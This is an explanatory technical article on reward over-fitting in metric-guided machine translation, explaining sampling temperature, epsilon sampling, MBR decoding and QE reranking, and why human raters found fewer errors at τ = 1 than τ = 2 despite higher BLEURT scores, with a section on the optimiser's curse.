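# Reward over-fitting in metric-guided translation, and why human raters preferred a lower sampling temperature

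## How a learned metric chooses a translation

In metric-guided translation, a machine translation system generates many candidate translations of a sentence, a separate program (the quality metric) scores them, and the highest-scoring candidate becomes the output. The metric is usually a neural network trained to predict how human raters would judge a translation. Its predictions are sometimes wrong, so choosing the highest score can select a translation that the metric overrates instead of a good one. Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes (2023), in *Epsilon Sampling Rocks*, call it "reward over-fitting" when the score improves but the translations, as judged by humans, do not.

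### The most probable translation

A neural translation model writes a sentence one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the models discussed here typically have a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. At each step, the model uses the source sentence and the tokens so far to give every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole translation is the product of the probabilities the model gave to each of its tokens.

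The natural plan is to output the translation with the highest probability, but there are too many to check, so programs use shortcuts. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step and never goes back, so it can miss the most probable sentence. If one first word has probability 0.60 and its best continuation has 0.40, the total is 0.24. If another first word has probability 0.30 and its best continuation has 0.90, the total is 0.27, but greedy decoding has already chosen the first word. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial translations. At each step it extends each of them by every possible token and keeps the n most probable results, until the best one is complete. In this example, beam search with n = 2 would find the sentence with probability 0.27.

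For years beam search was the standard method, and it worked well partly because it often failed to find the most probable translation. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a slow algorithm that is guaranteed to find that translation, and ran it on 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German. On BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a human translation, greedy decoding scored 29.3, beam search with n = 10 scored 30.3, and exact search scored 2.1. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Each additional token multiplies a translation's probability by a number below one, so long translations tend to be less probable, and an empty one can be the most probable of all. The 51.8% figure is specific to 2019 models, but the point about beam search is more general.

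Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blamed such failures on the search for the single most probable translation (the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, translation), whereas many researchers had taken them as evidence against the models or their training. The most probable translation is nearly arbitrary when probability is spread thinly over many candidates, as it was in the models they tested. They drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence from their own models. On news text between English and German, the 1,000 samples together covered on average less than a tenth of the total probability, and the output of beam search was among them for fewer than half of the sentences. For Nepali and Sinhala, it was among them for fewer than one in ten.

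A translation model can assign a much higher probability to a poor translation than to a good one. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, give the example of the German sentence "Der Ausbruch sei 'mit Ansage' gekommen", which means that an outbreak was foreseeable. Beam search translated it word for word as "The outbreak came 'with announcement'", with a log-probability of −2.82. A human translator wrote "The outbreak occurred 'predictably'", and the model gave this a log-probability of −18.1. If those are natural logarithms, the clumsy version was about four million times as probable as the good one.

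On the English-to-German news test, one random translation scored 20.5 on METEOR (another word-matching measure), against 34.9 for beam search. But when Eikema and Aziz used the human reference to pick the best of 30 random translations, the score rose to 35.7. That score is slightly inflated because they used METEOR for both picking and grading. Still, the 30 evidently included good translations, and the system lacked a way to pick them out without seeing the reference.

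### Sampling and temperature

How good the pool is depends on how the system draws from the model, and the main control is the sampling temperature, τ. The program raises each next-token probability p to the power 1/τ and then divides by the total, so that the results again add up to one:

q(token) = p(token)^(1/τ) ÷ (sum of p^(1/τ) over all tokens)

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) gives an equivalent definition, in which the network's raw outputs are divided by the temperature before they become probabilities. At τ = 1 the distribution is unchanged. Below 1 it sharpens towards the most likely tokens, and above 1 it flattens.

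In an invented example, there are four possible next tokens. At τ = 2 the power is one half, so the program takes the square root of each token's probability. The roots are 0.775, 0.548, 0.300 and 0.100, which sum to 1.722. Dividing each root by that sum gives the fourth column of the table.

| Token | Model's probability | τ = 0.5 | τ = 2 | τ = 2, with ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| house | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
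| home | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| building | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| mouse | 0.01 | under 0.001 | 0.06 | 0 |

Raising τ from 1 to 2 increases the chance of drawing the wrong word, "mouse", from one in a hundred to about one in seventeen. If all 20 steps of a translation had the same chance of a wrong word as this one, 18% of translations would contain at least one at τ = 1, and 70% would at τ = 2.

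The problem is worse with real vocabularies because they contain so many unlikely tokens. Suppose one sensible token has probability 0.90 and ten thousand senseless ones share the remaining 0.10 equally. At τ = 2, the senseless tokens together get 97% of the probability. Most samplers therefore cut off the tail of the distribution, and four methods for doing so are relevant here.

*Ancestral sampling* cuts off nothing. It draws each token from the full distribution, at whatever temperature the user has set.

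*Top-k sampling* chooses only from the k most probable tokens. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) used it with k = 10 because completely random sampling let in very unlikely words that damaged the rest of the story. Because k is fixed, top-k keeps poor tokens when only one or two make sense, and discards most of the good ones when hundreds do.

Holtzman and colleagues introduced *nucleus sampling*, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the table, p = 0.9 keeps "house" and "home" and drops the rest. The size of the set now adapts to the model's certainty, but it can grow large. In *Epsilon Sampling Rocks*, Freitag and colleagues show a translation step at which reaching 0.9 takes almost 400 tokens, many of them very improbable.

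*Epsilon sampling* keeps every token whose probability reaches a threshold ε. Hewitt, Manning and Liang introduced it in 2022. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* treats a language model's output as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary. Training encourages this mixture because the penalty for giving an observed word almost no probability is enormous. On that view, a token with a substantial probability must belong to the true distribution, while a token with a tiny one may come only from the uniform part. The paper also notes that a fixed threshold removes good tokens when many continuations are reasonable. After the opening word "The", for example, there are thousands, each with a small probability. Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes thought this mattered less in translation, where the source sentence leaves few reasonable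 continuations. In one example from their data, all but five tokens had probabilities below 0.02, but together those thousands of low-probability tokens held 21.4% of the total.

In the formula that Freitag and colleagues used, the threshold applies to the model's original probability, before temperature is applied. With ε = 0.02, "mouse", at 0.01, is therefore excluded at every temperature. If they had applied temperature first, "mouse" would have risen to 0.06 at τ = 2 and passed the threshold. Epsilon sampling thus makes a high temperature usable, because the senseless tail never gets 97% of the probability. Temperature still affects the words that remain. In the last column of the table, "building", the model's third choice, has twice its original share.

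### What the metrics measure, and what the raters measure

The older metrics compare a translation with a human reference by counting shared pieces of text. For runs of each length from one to four words, BLEU computes the fraction of the translation's runs that also occur in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four fractions and penalises translations that are too short. chrF compares runs of characters instead, which gives partial credit for the right word with a different ending. Both metrics take little compute, but neither accounts for paraphrase. A second human translator rendered the outbreak sentence as "The outbreak happened 'on cue'", which is as correct as the "predictably" version but shares no words with it beyond "The outbreak".

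Learned metrics are meant to score meaning rather than wording. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) introduced one such metric, BLEURT, for English. It starts from BERT, a network already trained on large amounts of text. They first trained it on about 6.5 million artificial sentence pairs, made from Wikipedia sentences by masking words and having BERT fill the gaps, translating into another language and back, or deleting words at random. Then they trained it on at least several thousand human ratings, adjusting the network to reduce the squared difference between its score and the rater's. The later multilingual version was trained on ratings collected by WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Its developers also added artificial examples, such as random sentence pairs, because the metric had to handle very bad translations, which are common in a pool of random draws.

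BLEURT takes the translation and the reference as input. COMET (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) also takes the source sentence. It turns all three into vectors and computes a score from how they differ. Rei and colleagues trained some versions to predict a rating directly, and another to place the better of two translations closer to the source and the reference than the worse one.

A third kind of metric, quality estimation (QE), scores a translation using only the source and the translation itself, without a reference. A single network can now score translations with or without a reference. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, trained MetricX-25 on a mixture of both kinds of example, with ratings from a decade of WMT data. The team again added artificial bad translations, including fluent sentences unrelated to the source. Developers add such examples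 when ordinary rating data contain too few errors of that kind.

Learned metrics are much better at ranking whole systems, where errors average out over many sentences, than at ranking individual translations, which is what choosing a candidate requires. On the English-to-German data from WMT 2024, MetricX-25 matched the human ordering of two translations of the same sentence in about 55% of cases (ties were allowed), with or without a reference translation.

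The learned metrics used in most of the decoding experiments are also no longer the best available. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reproduces results from WMT 2026, in which large language models acting as judges lead. Metrics are evaluated on individual translations by correlating differences in metric score with differences in human score. The best official entry, a Gemini model working without references, reached 0.736. The 2022 version of COMET reached 0.610, hardly better than chrF at 0.601, and it did worse than chrF at ranking systems. COMETKiwi, a QE metric of the same generation, scored 0.426. A year earlier, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie et al., 2025) reported that large language models were strong at evaluating whole systems, but that older reference-based metrics beat them on individual segments.

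The experiments that matter most for this topic measure human judgments of quality with MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), in the form that Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) developed for translation research in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. Professional translators read each segment in its document, highlight every error, and label its type and severity. A major error, which is a real mistake of meaning or grammar, adds 5 points to the segment's score. A minor imperfection adds 1, a minor punctuation error adds 0.1, and matters of taste add nothing. A segment too garbled to analyse gets 25, the maximum, since raters mark no more than five errors per segment. A translation with one major error, two minor ones and a misplaced comma scores 7.1. A system's score is the average over raters and segments, and lower is better.

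Freitag, Foster and colleagues chose the weight of 5 for major errors after trying weights from 1 to 10, because it gave the best compromise between ranking systems stably and being able to tell them apart. On English-to-German news from 2020, their method ranked all three human translations ahead of every machine translation, with scores from 0.75 to 1.41 against 2.02 for the best system. The crowd workers in their comparison separated human from machine translations less clearly.

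### Picking the winner

With a pool of candidates and a metric, the system still needs a rule for combining them. BLEURT and COMET compare a translation with a reference, and at the moment of translating there is none. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding gets around this by letting the sampled translations stand in as references. Each candidate h receives its average score against all N of these pseudo-references y:

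score(h) = (1/N) × (sum of u(h, y) over all N pseudo-references)

Here u is the utility metric, which decoding uses to choose the candidate with the highest average score. The candidates and pseudo-references usually come from the same set of samples.

Suppose the pool contains three translations, A, B and C. The metric gives 0.8 for A against B, 0.6 for A against C and 0.7 for B against C. Each score is the same in either direction, and any translation scores 1 against itself.

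| Candidate | against A | against B | against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.77 |

B wins because it is the most like the others. It would win even if the model gave C the highest probability, since the calculation doesn't use probabilities. Probability still affects the result indirectly, through sampling. In *Epsilon Sampling Rocks*, Freitag and colleagues draw samples independently and keep duplicates, so a probable translation tends to appear several times, and each copy raises its average. If C had appeared twice in a pool of four, it would have won with an average of 0.825 to B's 0.80. Raising the temperature makes duplicates rarer.

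Searching for the most probable translation is a special case of the same rule. As Eikema and Aziz note, it is MBR decoding with a utility of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. That utility seems an odd choice, because a sentence usually has many good translations and a near miss is worth nearly as much as an exact match. Eikema and Aziz's own trial of MBR, with METEOR as the utility and only 30 samples, was encouraging but mixed. It beat beam search when translating into Nepali and Sinhala but lost to it between English and German. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues introduced neural metrics to MBR decoding in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, using BLEURT as the utility.

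Freitag and colleagues also explained that MBR would ideally average over the translations that humans would write, but uses the model's translations instead. This assumes that the model resembles human translators well enough, and that the metric gives sensible scores when the "reference" is a machine's guess, perhaps a bad one. Even if both assumptions hold, they warned, the winning candidate may be unlike anything the metric was designed to score, and then a high score doesn't guarantee that a human would rate the translation highly.

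The alternative is QE reranking, which drops the pseudo-references. It uses a reference-free metric to score each candidate against the source sentence, then selects the one with the highest score. Outside translation, this procedure is called best-of-N selection. In the example above, B would gain no advantage from resembling A and C, and if the QE metric scored C highest, the procedure would select C, however unusual it was.

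MBR protects only against metric errors that vary from one pseudo-reference to the next, because a candidate has to score well against the whole pool and one lucky score is not enough. If the metric fails to penalize a certain mistake whichever pseudo-reference it uses, averaging over a thousand comparisons does not correct the error.

MBR also requires far more computation. Both methods generate N candidates, but QE reranking then calls the metric N times, while MBR calls it N² times, once for each pairing. With the 1,024 samples per sentence used in *Epsilon Sampling Rocks*, QE reranking needs 1,024 calls and MBR needs 1,048,576. Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes considered MBR at this scale impractical for most uses. Both techniques still became common enough in competitions that the organisers of WMT 2025 name them in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025)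 as a possible source of bias in automatic rankings.

A higher sampling temperature produces more varied candidates, which should help when the pool is large and the metric is strong. When Freitag and colleagues raised τ from 1 to 2 with ε fixed at 0.02, the BLEURT scores of the chosen translations rose in three of the four language directions they tested. But when professional translators marked the errors in the chosen translations, those sampled at τ = 2 were worse in all four directions.

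## The human evaluation that varied sampling temperature

In *Epsilon Sampling Rocks*, Freitag and colleagues mainly tested which sampling method gives MBR decoding the best translations, with temperature as a side question. Their human evaluation included epsilon sampling at τ = 1 and τ = 2, with everything else the same, and they report the result in one bullet point. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with human raters since, so the details of this experiment matter a lot.

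### How the settings reached the raters

The translation models were Transformers (the standard neural network design for language) with 581 million parameters, small by today's standards. Freitag and colleagues trained them on 625 million examples of web text for English and German and 1.32 billion for English and Chinese. They tested both directions of each pair on newstest2021, the news test set from WMT 2021. For each source sentence they drew 1,024 samples, which served as both candidates and pseudo-references, and they used BLEURT as the utility metric. Their baseline was beam search with a beam size of 4, since larger beams gave no improvement.

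Each sampler has a temperature, a cut-off or both, and professional raters cannot assess every combination. So Freitag and colleagues first tried a range of settings on English–German, used BLEURT to score the chosen translations against a human reference, and sent one or two settings per sampler to the raters. They then used the same settings in the other three directions.

Because this procedure selects settings by BLEURT score, it favours those that BLEURT overrates. The search also ran on newstest2021 itself, so the final English–German BLEURT scores are probably slightly too high for the selected settings. The search selected epsilon sampling with τ = 2 and ε = 0.02 because it had the highest BLEURT score of any epsilon setting. The version with τ = 1 was included as a control to measure the direct effect of temperature, and it received the best human scores of any machine output in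 the study.

The search also showed that the best temperature depends on the number of candidates. A low temperature gave higher BLEURT scores under every sampler when there were few candidates, but a higher temperature did better when there were many, except under top-k sampling, where the temperature settings scored almost the same.

With a pool of one, MBR outputs a random draw, and random draws are better when the model keeps to its likely words. As the pool grows, the average candidate matters less and the best few matter more. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that one draw in 5,000 is excellent at a low temperature and one in 500 at a high temperature, but that ordinary draws are worse at the high temperature. With five draws, the pool contains an excellent translation 0.1% of the time at the low temperature and 1% at the high one, so the output is almost always an ordinary draw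 and the low temperature gives better results. With 1,024 draws, the chances rise to 19% and 87%. Freitag and colleagues reason in much the same way: a large pool can include more improbable translations, some of which may be better than the probable ones. But this only works if the metric can tell the excellent translation from all the bad ones that the higher temperature also produces.

### Why τ = 2 ruined the other samplers

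Only epsilon sampling worked well at τ = 2. With 1,024 candidates, ancestral sampling at that temperature scored 45 on BLEURT, top-k sampling 65 and nucleus sampling 70. Beam search scored 74.4 and epsilon sampling at τ = 2 scored 79.6.

For ancestral sampling, the long tail of the vocabulary is enough to explain the collapse, since at τ = 2 most of the probability can move to senseless tokens. Top-k sampling removes that tail but still fails where the model is confident. If the model gives the right word a probability of 0.95 and nine wrong ones 0.002 each, sampling with k = 10 keeps all ten. The sampler then draws a wrong word about 2% of the time at τ = 1 and 29% of the time at τ = 2. Over 20 such steps, the share of translations without a wrong word drops from 69% to about 0.1%, or roughly one in a pool of 1,024. That translation would also be hard to find with MBR, because almost all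 of the pseudo-references used for comparison would contain wrong words too.

Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 would keep only the right word at that step. At uncertain steps, however, it can take hundreds of tokens to reach 0.9, and a high temperature makes the worst of them much more likely. Epsilon sampling with ε = 0.02 can keep at most 50 tokens, because 50 probabilities of 0.02 add up to 1, and it usually keeps only a handful.

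### What the raters found

Seven professional translators marked errors in the English–German output, five in German–English, and four in each of the Chinese directions. The table gives the BLEURT score first (higher is better) and then the MQM score (lower is better).

| Direction | Epsilon, τ = 1 | Epsilon, τ = 2 | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 78.6 / 1.04 | 79.6 / 1.26 | 74.4 / 1.36 |
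| English–Chinese | 67.2 / 3.61 | 68.9 / 4.40 | 61.9 / 4.77 |
| German–English | 76.1 / 1.07 | 76.4 / 1.25 | 74.5 / 1.43 |
| Chinese–English | 70.2 / 3.02 | 70.1 / 3.38 | 65.8 / 3.61 |

Raising the temperature increased the MQM score by 12% to 22%. The 0.22-point difference in English–German is equivalent to one extra major error in every 23 segments, compared with about one in every six in English–Chinese. Freitag and colleagues ran a permutation test, which checks how often randomly reshuffled scores would produce a gap as large, and all four differences were significant at p = 0.001.

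MBR at τ = 2 was still better than beam search everywhere, but it lost between half and just over two thirds of the improvement over beam search that MBR achieved at τ = 1.

Although the translations got worse in all four directions, BLEURT rose in three of them, by 1.0, 1.7 and 0.3 points. In Chinese–English it fell, but by only 0.1. Strictly speaking, only the first three are cases of reward over-fitting, because the optimised score did not rise in the fourth.

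The raters also assessed four other MBR settings, and BLEURT looks less reliable when these are included. Epsilon sampling at τ = 1 had the best MQM score of the six MBR settings in every direction, but the lowest BLEURT score in three directions. In English–German and English–Chinese, epsilon sampling at τ = 2 had the highest BLEURT score and the worst MQM score. BLEURT did better in Chinese–English, where the setting it scored lowest (nucleus sampling at τ = 1.5) also had the most errors.

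The inflation begins below τ = 2, since BLEURT already overrated MBR output, relative to good human work, at the temperature that the raters' scores favoured. The study also scored a second human translation for each direction. In English–German it got 76.1 on BLEURT, below all six MBR settings, and 0.55 on MQM, about half the score of the best of them. The pattern was similar in English–Chinese (63.5 and 1.86). In Chinese–English the human translation got 69.6 on BLEURT, slightly below the best machine output, and 1.53 on MQM, again about half the machine's score. In German–English, however, the human translation contained many errors, and MBR at τ = 1 beat it on both measures.

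### What the other measures showed

Freitag and colleagues also scored the translations with metrics they had not used for selection. Each cell below gives the value at τ = 1, then at τ = 2. COMET20 is the 2020 version of COMET, and the last column is the average log-probability that the translation model gave the output.

| Direction | COMET20 | BLEU | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 61.9 → 60.0 | 34.7 → 27.5 | −10.8 → −20.5 |
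| English–Chinese | 44.1 → 45.1 | 29.6 → 26.6 | −13.4 → −23.4 |
| German–English | 62.8 → 60.5 | 33.1 → 28.2 | −6.9 → −11.4 |
| Chinese–English | 43.4 → 41.8 | 26.4 → 22.3 | −18.3 → −28.4 |

Using COMET20 as a held-out metric would have revealed the problem in three translation directions. But COMET20 rose by a point in English–Chinese, where raters found the largest deterioration. One possible reason is that developers train both metrics on human ratings of machine translations, so they may share some mistakes, but the experiment can't settle that.

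BLEU fell in all four directions, in agreement with the raters, but this does not show that BLEU is the better metric. The raters found the most errors in beam search output, yet its BLEU score tied with the best MBR setting in English–Chinese and beat all of them in the other directions. Translations drawn at a higher temperature stray further from the usual wording, which lowers BLEU whether or not they are correct. BLEU can also fall without any change of temperature. In *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) kept the sampler fixed and selected English–German translations with BLEURT. The BLEURT score rose by 7.4 points over a baseline without MBR, while BLEU fell by 1.4.

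If the reported log-probabilities are natural logarithms, a typical English–German translation chosen at τ = 2 was about 16,000 times less probable than one chosen at τ = 1. Low probability alone doesn't make a translation bad, since the human translation was even less probable, at −30.6, and had far fewer errors. But a human translator picks an unlikely word because it fits, whereas a sampler at a high temperature picks it by chance, so filtering out words that don't fit depends on the metric.

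### The low-probability tokens

In an appendix, Freitag and colleagues suggest why epsilon sampling succeeded. They suspected that serious errors tend to start with a token to which the model gave a low probability, so they looked up the probabilities of the words that raters had marked as major errors.

The paper gives three German sentences with several translations of each. The first is about a security service monitoring a curfew. Epsilon sampling at τ = 1 led to "A security guard supervises the curfew", which the raters accepted. Top-k sampling led to a guard who "keeps watch over the area", and nucleus sampling to one who watches "the premises". The raters marked "area" and "premises" as major errors, and the model had given each a probability below 0.02. In the second sentence, a minister plans to inspect other industries under strict rules for the meat industry, and the improbable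 token in both marked spans is "new". The third is a headline about someone who has arrived professionally but not yet privately, which nucleus sampling turned into "Newly arrived in professional life". In this example, the first token of every marked span had a probability below 0.02. Every major error in the three examples therefore contained a token that ε = 0.02 would have excluded, so epsilon sampling could not have produced any of those translations.

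Three examples can show that such errors happen but not how common they are, and Freitag and colleagues don't give a count over all the marked errors or explain how they chose these sentences. They also don't compare the errors with correct text, and good translations contain improbable tokens too. The human rendering "The outbreak occurred 'predictably'", with a log-probability of −18.1 for a handful of tokens, almost certainly has at least one token with a probability below 0.02. If one token in twenty of a faultless translation fell below that threshold, 23% of its five-token stretches would contain such a token. Proper support for the explanation would require evidence that marked spans contain improbable tokens much more often than unmarked spans of the same length.

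The explanation also cannot account for the difference between τ = 1 and τ = 2, which is a bigger problem if the question is temperature. The threshold applies to the model's original probabilities, so epsilon sampling at τ = 2 excludes every token below 0.02, just as it does at τ = 1. Raters still found more errors at τ = 2. Those extra errors must have come from choosing the model's second, third or fourth option too often, or from combining options that were each acceptable alone. All the faulty translations in the appendix came from top-k or nucleus sampling, so they are evidence about where to cut the distribution, but provide very little evidence about how far to flatten what remains.

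### What the experiment leaves open

The raters marked errors rather than choosing between two translations, and the translations from τ = 1 had a lower weighted error total on average. Freitag and colleagues describe this by writing that humans "tend to prefer" those translations, but a reader who saw both versions side by side might sometimes pick the livelier one from τ = 2, since MQM gives no credit for good style. The paper also reports only average scores, so it isn't clear whether the extra error points at τ = 2 came from serious errors in a few sentences or small errors in many. It also isn't clear which kinds of error became more common, which would have been a useful clue to what BLEURT was missing.

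With the sampler held fixed, the human evaluation compared only two temperatures, using one utility metric. Two temperatures aren't enough to show where the best one lies, and even the BLEURT search tried epsilon sampling only at 1 and 2. Less randomness isn't always better, since beam search, which involves none, did worst in all four directions. Lowering the temperature must also stop helping at some point, because as τ approaches zero, every sample becomes the greedy translation and MBR has no alternatives to choose from. The best value could be 0.7 or 1.3 as easily as 1.

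The effect of temperature also depends on which tokens the sampler allows. In German–English, nucleus sampling at τ = 1.5 had fewer errors than ancestral sampling at τ = 1 (MQM scores of 1.22 and 1.40), presumably because it excluded the least likely tokens. But the two were nearly equal in English–Chinese (4.09 and 4.12), and ancestral sampling was slightly better in the other two directions.

Freitag and colleagues say that a high temperature "might be exploiting weaknesses in the utility", and refer to earlier work on COMET's blind spots, but they don't test the idea. A worse pool of candidates at τ = 2 could be only part of the explanation. If BLEURT scores had reflected the decline, they would have fallen, but in three directions they rose, even when measured against a human reference. So BLEURT either missed the additional errors or gave higher scores to something in those translations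 that MQM doesn't count. It is unclear how much the selection contributed. Choosing the highest of 1,024 imperfect scores tends to favour overrated candidates, and a more varied pool may contain more of them. But errors may instead have become more common throughout the pool, with BLEURT failing to filter them out.

Raters could have separated these possibilities by assessing random candidates from both pools along with the winners. If the random candidates had worsened as much as the winners, there would be little reason to blame the selection. Another test would be to choose from the same two pools with a different metric and see whether τ = 2 still lost.

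The 1,024 samples served as both candidates and pseudo-references, so Freitag and colleagues changed both when they raised the temperature. Ohashi, Honda and colleagues (2024), in *On the True Distribution Approximation of Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding*, separated the two, although they varied the sampler and not the temperature. They drew 100 candidates and 100 pseudo-references for each of 1,000 sentences, translating between English and German and between English and Russian. Epsilon sampling produced the best candidates, as measured by how well the best one in the pool scored against the human reference. But with the candidates fixed, nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 produced better pseudo-references than epsilon sampling in all four directions, though the differences were small (87.82 against 87.74 on COMET in English–German, for example). So a temperature of 2 could have made the translations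 worse through bad candidates, bad pseudo-references, or both.

Ohashi and colleagues also tested the 2023 paper's suggestion about why epsilon sampling works. Epsilon sampling's 1,024 samples covered more of the model's total probability than those of the other samplers, which Freitag and colleagues took as a possible sign of more diverse translations and better estimates of utility. But when Ohashi and colleagues compared six sets of pseudo-references, coverage had almost no correlation with MBR performance in three translation directions and a weak one in the fourth, and in all four the sign was the opposite of what the suggestion implied. Performance was much better predicted by how typical the human reference was of the samples, as measured by outlier-detection methods. If that holds more widely, a high temperature could harm the pseudo-references by making them less like human translations.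 However, the comparison covered only six settings, and Ohashi and colleagues used the same version of COMET to choose and grade the translations, so any over-fitting to COMET would have counted as success.

### Later tests of temperature

The studies since 2023 that varied temperature in MBR or reranking used automatic measures, and those that used human raters kept the temperature fixed. Low temperatures did better in two studies, as they had with small pools in the 2023 search.

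Vernikos and Popescu-Belis (2024), in *Don't Rank, Combine! Combining Machine Translation Hypotheses Using Quality Estimation*, varied the temperature with a language model and a dedicated translation model. Their default pool had five candidates. They tested QE reranking and their own method, which splices together parts of different candidates, using COMETKiwi for selection and BLEURT for grading. On English–German, the best results came at temperatures between 0.4 and 0.6, and quality dropped noticeably at high temperatures. Using separate metrics for selection and grading is better than using one for both, but without human ratings we can't tell whether BLEURT and COMETKiwi were wrong about the same translations.

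*A Single Model Ensemble Framework for Neural Machine Translation using Pivot Translation* (2025) shows a trade-off between candidate diversity and quality in a small Korean–Italian comparison. At τ = 1, the average candidate scored 84.94 on COMET, and MBR raised that to 86.57. At τ = 0, the average candidate scored 86.62, and MBR raised that only to 86.70. MBR helped far more at the higher temperature because the candidates differed more, but they were also worse on average. The final COMET scores were so close that a larger candidate pool might have reversed the order. The lower temperature also scored higher on BLEU, by a wider margin (14.10 against 13.53).

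Amballa, Parashar and colleagues (2024) could not have detected even severe over-fitting in *Quasi-random Multi-Sample Inference for Large Language Models*, because they used COMET as both the utility metric and the measure of quality. They ran MBR with 20 samples at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, noted that higher temperatures gave more diverse samples, and used τ = 1 for their main results. If they had repeated the 2023 experiment with BLEURT in both roles, they would have concluded that τ = 2 was better in three of the four directions.

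The available theory doesn't help much either. *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) sets an upper limit on how far MBR's choice can fall short of the best achievable utility, and an appendix extends the result to sampling with a temperature t. Sampling from an altered distribution can increase this shortfall by up to twice the Wasserstein distance between that distribution and the model's own (roughly, how much probability must be moved to turn one into the other, multiplied by how far it must move). The appendix suggests that a large t might help when there are few samples, which is the opposite of what the experiments found. But its t differs from the τ used in practical samplers. The formula gives each whole translation a weight of e^(P/t), where P is the translation's probability. Since P lies between 0 and 1, at t = 1 the most probable translation can be at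 most about 2.7 times as likely as complete nonsense, so t = 1 doesn't return the model's own distribution. The result also measures quality by the utility itself, so it can't account for errors in the utility.

There is better evidence that a high temperature harms the candidates modern systems produce, before any metric chooses among them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On Temperature-Constrained Non-Deterministic Machine Translation*, sampled from 22 systems, most of them large language models, without cutting off the tail of the distribution. At τ = 0.5, ten samples per sentence varied in wording but mostly stayed close in meaning to the greedy translation. When they varied the temperature, only the lower settings preserved the meaning. These measurements were automatic, and because the tail was not cut off, the result resembles the collapse of ancestral sampling in 2023 more than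 the subtler decline under epsilon sampling.

The sampler from the 2023 paper has become a common default. Soetedjo and colleagues used ε = 0.02 in 2026, as did the experiments with the language model Tower-v2 in *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025). Both varied the utility metric and pool size, but neither compared temperatures. The same threshold also did well in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025), which tested ways to replace hallucinations (output detached from the source) from ALMA-7B-R, a language model trained for translation, by drawing new candidates and choosing among them. Epsilon sampling with ε = 0.02, followed by reranking, gave the best result and removed 99.6% of the hallucinations, as counted by an automatic detector. Most of the model's hallucinations were repetitive loops of text, much cruder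 failures than the errors that separated τ = 1 from τ = 2 in the human evaluation.

The missing experiment would combine a modern language model, a large pool of candidates, at least three temperatures and professional raters. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) included most of these elements in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*. They drew up to 1,024 candidates from Qwen2.5 models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters, selected the highest-scoring candidate with COMETKiwi, and had four bilingual annotators rate 50 English–Japanese segments for each model size. The selected translations received higher ratings than single samples at every size; for the 7-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 44.66 to 67.42. But every candidate came from nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 at a temperature of 1.0, so the annotators rated no translations sampled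 at a higher or lower temperature.

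## Why the winning score is inflated, and what temperature adds

Selection alone can make a metric's score rise while quality falls, even if the metric has no general preference for bad translations. To see how, write the metric's score u for a candidate as its true quality q (what professional raters would say on average) plus an error e:

u = q + e

The error is positive when the metric overrates a candidate and negative when it underrates one. Even if the errors average zero over the whole pool, they will average above zero among the winners, because a candidate with a positive error is more likely to win than an equally good one with a negative error.

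### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), a paper on decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation (sd) of 1. The highest of the three estimates exceeds the chosen option's true value by 0.85 on average. This gap grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly. It is 0.56 for two options, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten and 3.25 for 1,024, the pool size in the 2023 human evaluation.

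Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that holds for any unbiased estimates, whether or not their errors are normal. Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the option that is truly best. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's, so A's estimate is too high by at least as much as B's is. B is the same option whatever the estimates are, so the error in its estimate averages zero. The error in A's estimate must therefore average at least zero.

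The curse weakens when the options clearly differ in value, because noise then changes the choice less often. It weakens more slowly than the 2006 paper indicated, and Smith and Winkler corrected the figures in 2007. If three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, and the errors again have a standard deviation of 1, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time, but the winning estimate is still 0.54 too high on average (the original figure was 0.22).

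An error shared by all the candidates doesn't change which one wins. If a metric overrates every translation of a sentence by the same amount, the winner's score is too high, but so are all the others, and their ranking stays the same.

If all the candidates come from one pool and the metric's errors are about as large for each of them, the highest-scoring candidate is still the most likely to be the best, even though its score is inflated. Comparing scores can be misleading when they contain different amounts of noise, as with the winners from two sampling temperatures.

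When quality and error are independent and both follow normal distributions, there is an exact formula for how much of the winner's lead is real. Let m be the average quality in the pool. The expected quality of a candidate with score u is then

m + s × (u − m), where s = var(q) ÷ (var(q) + var(e))
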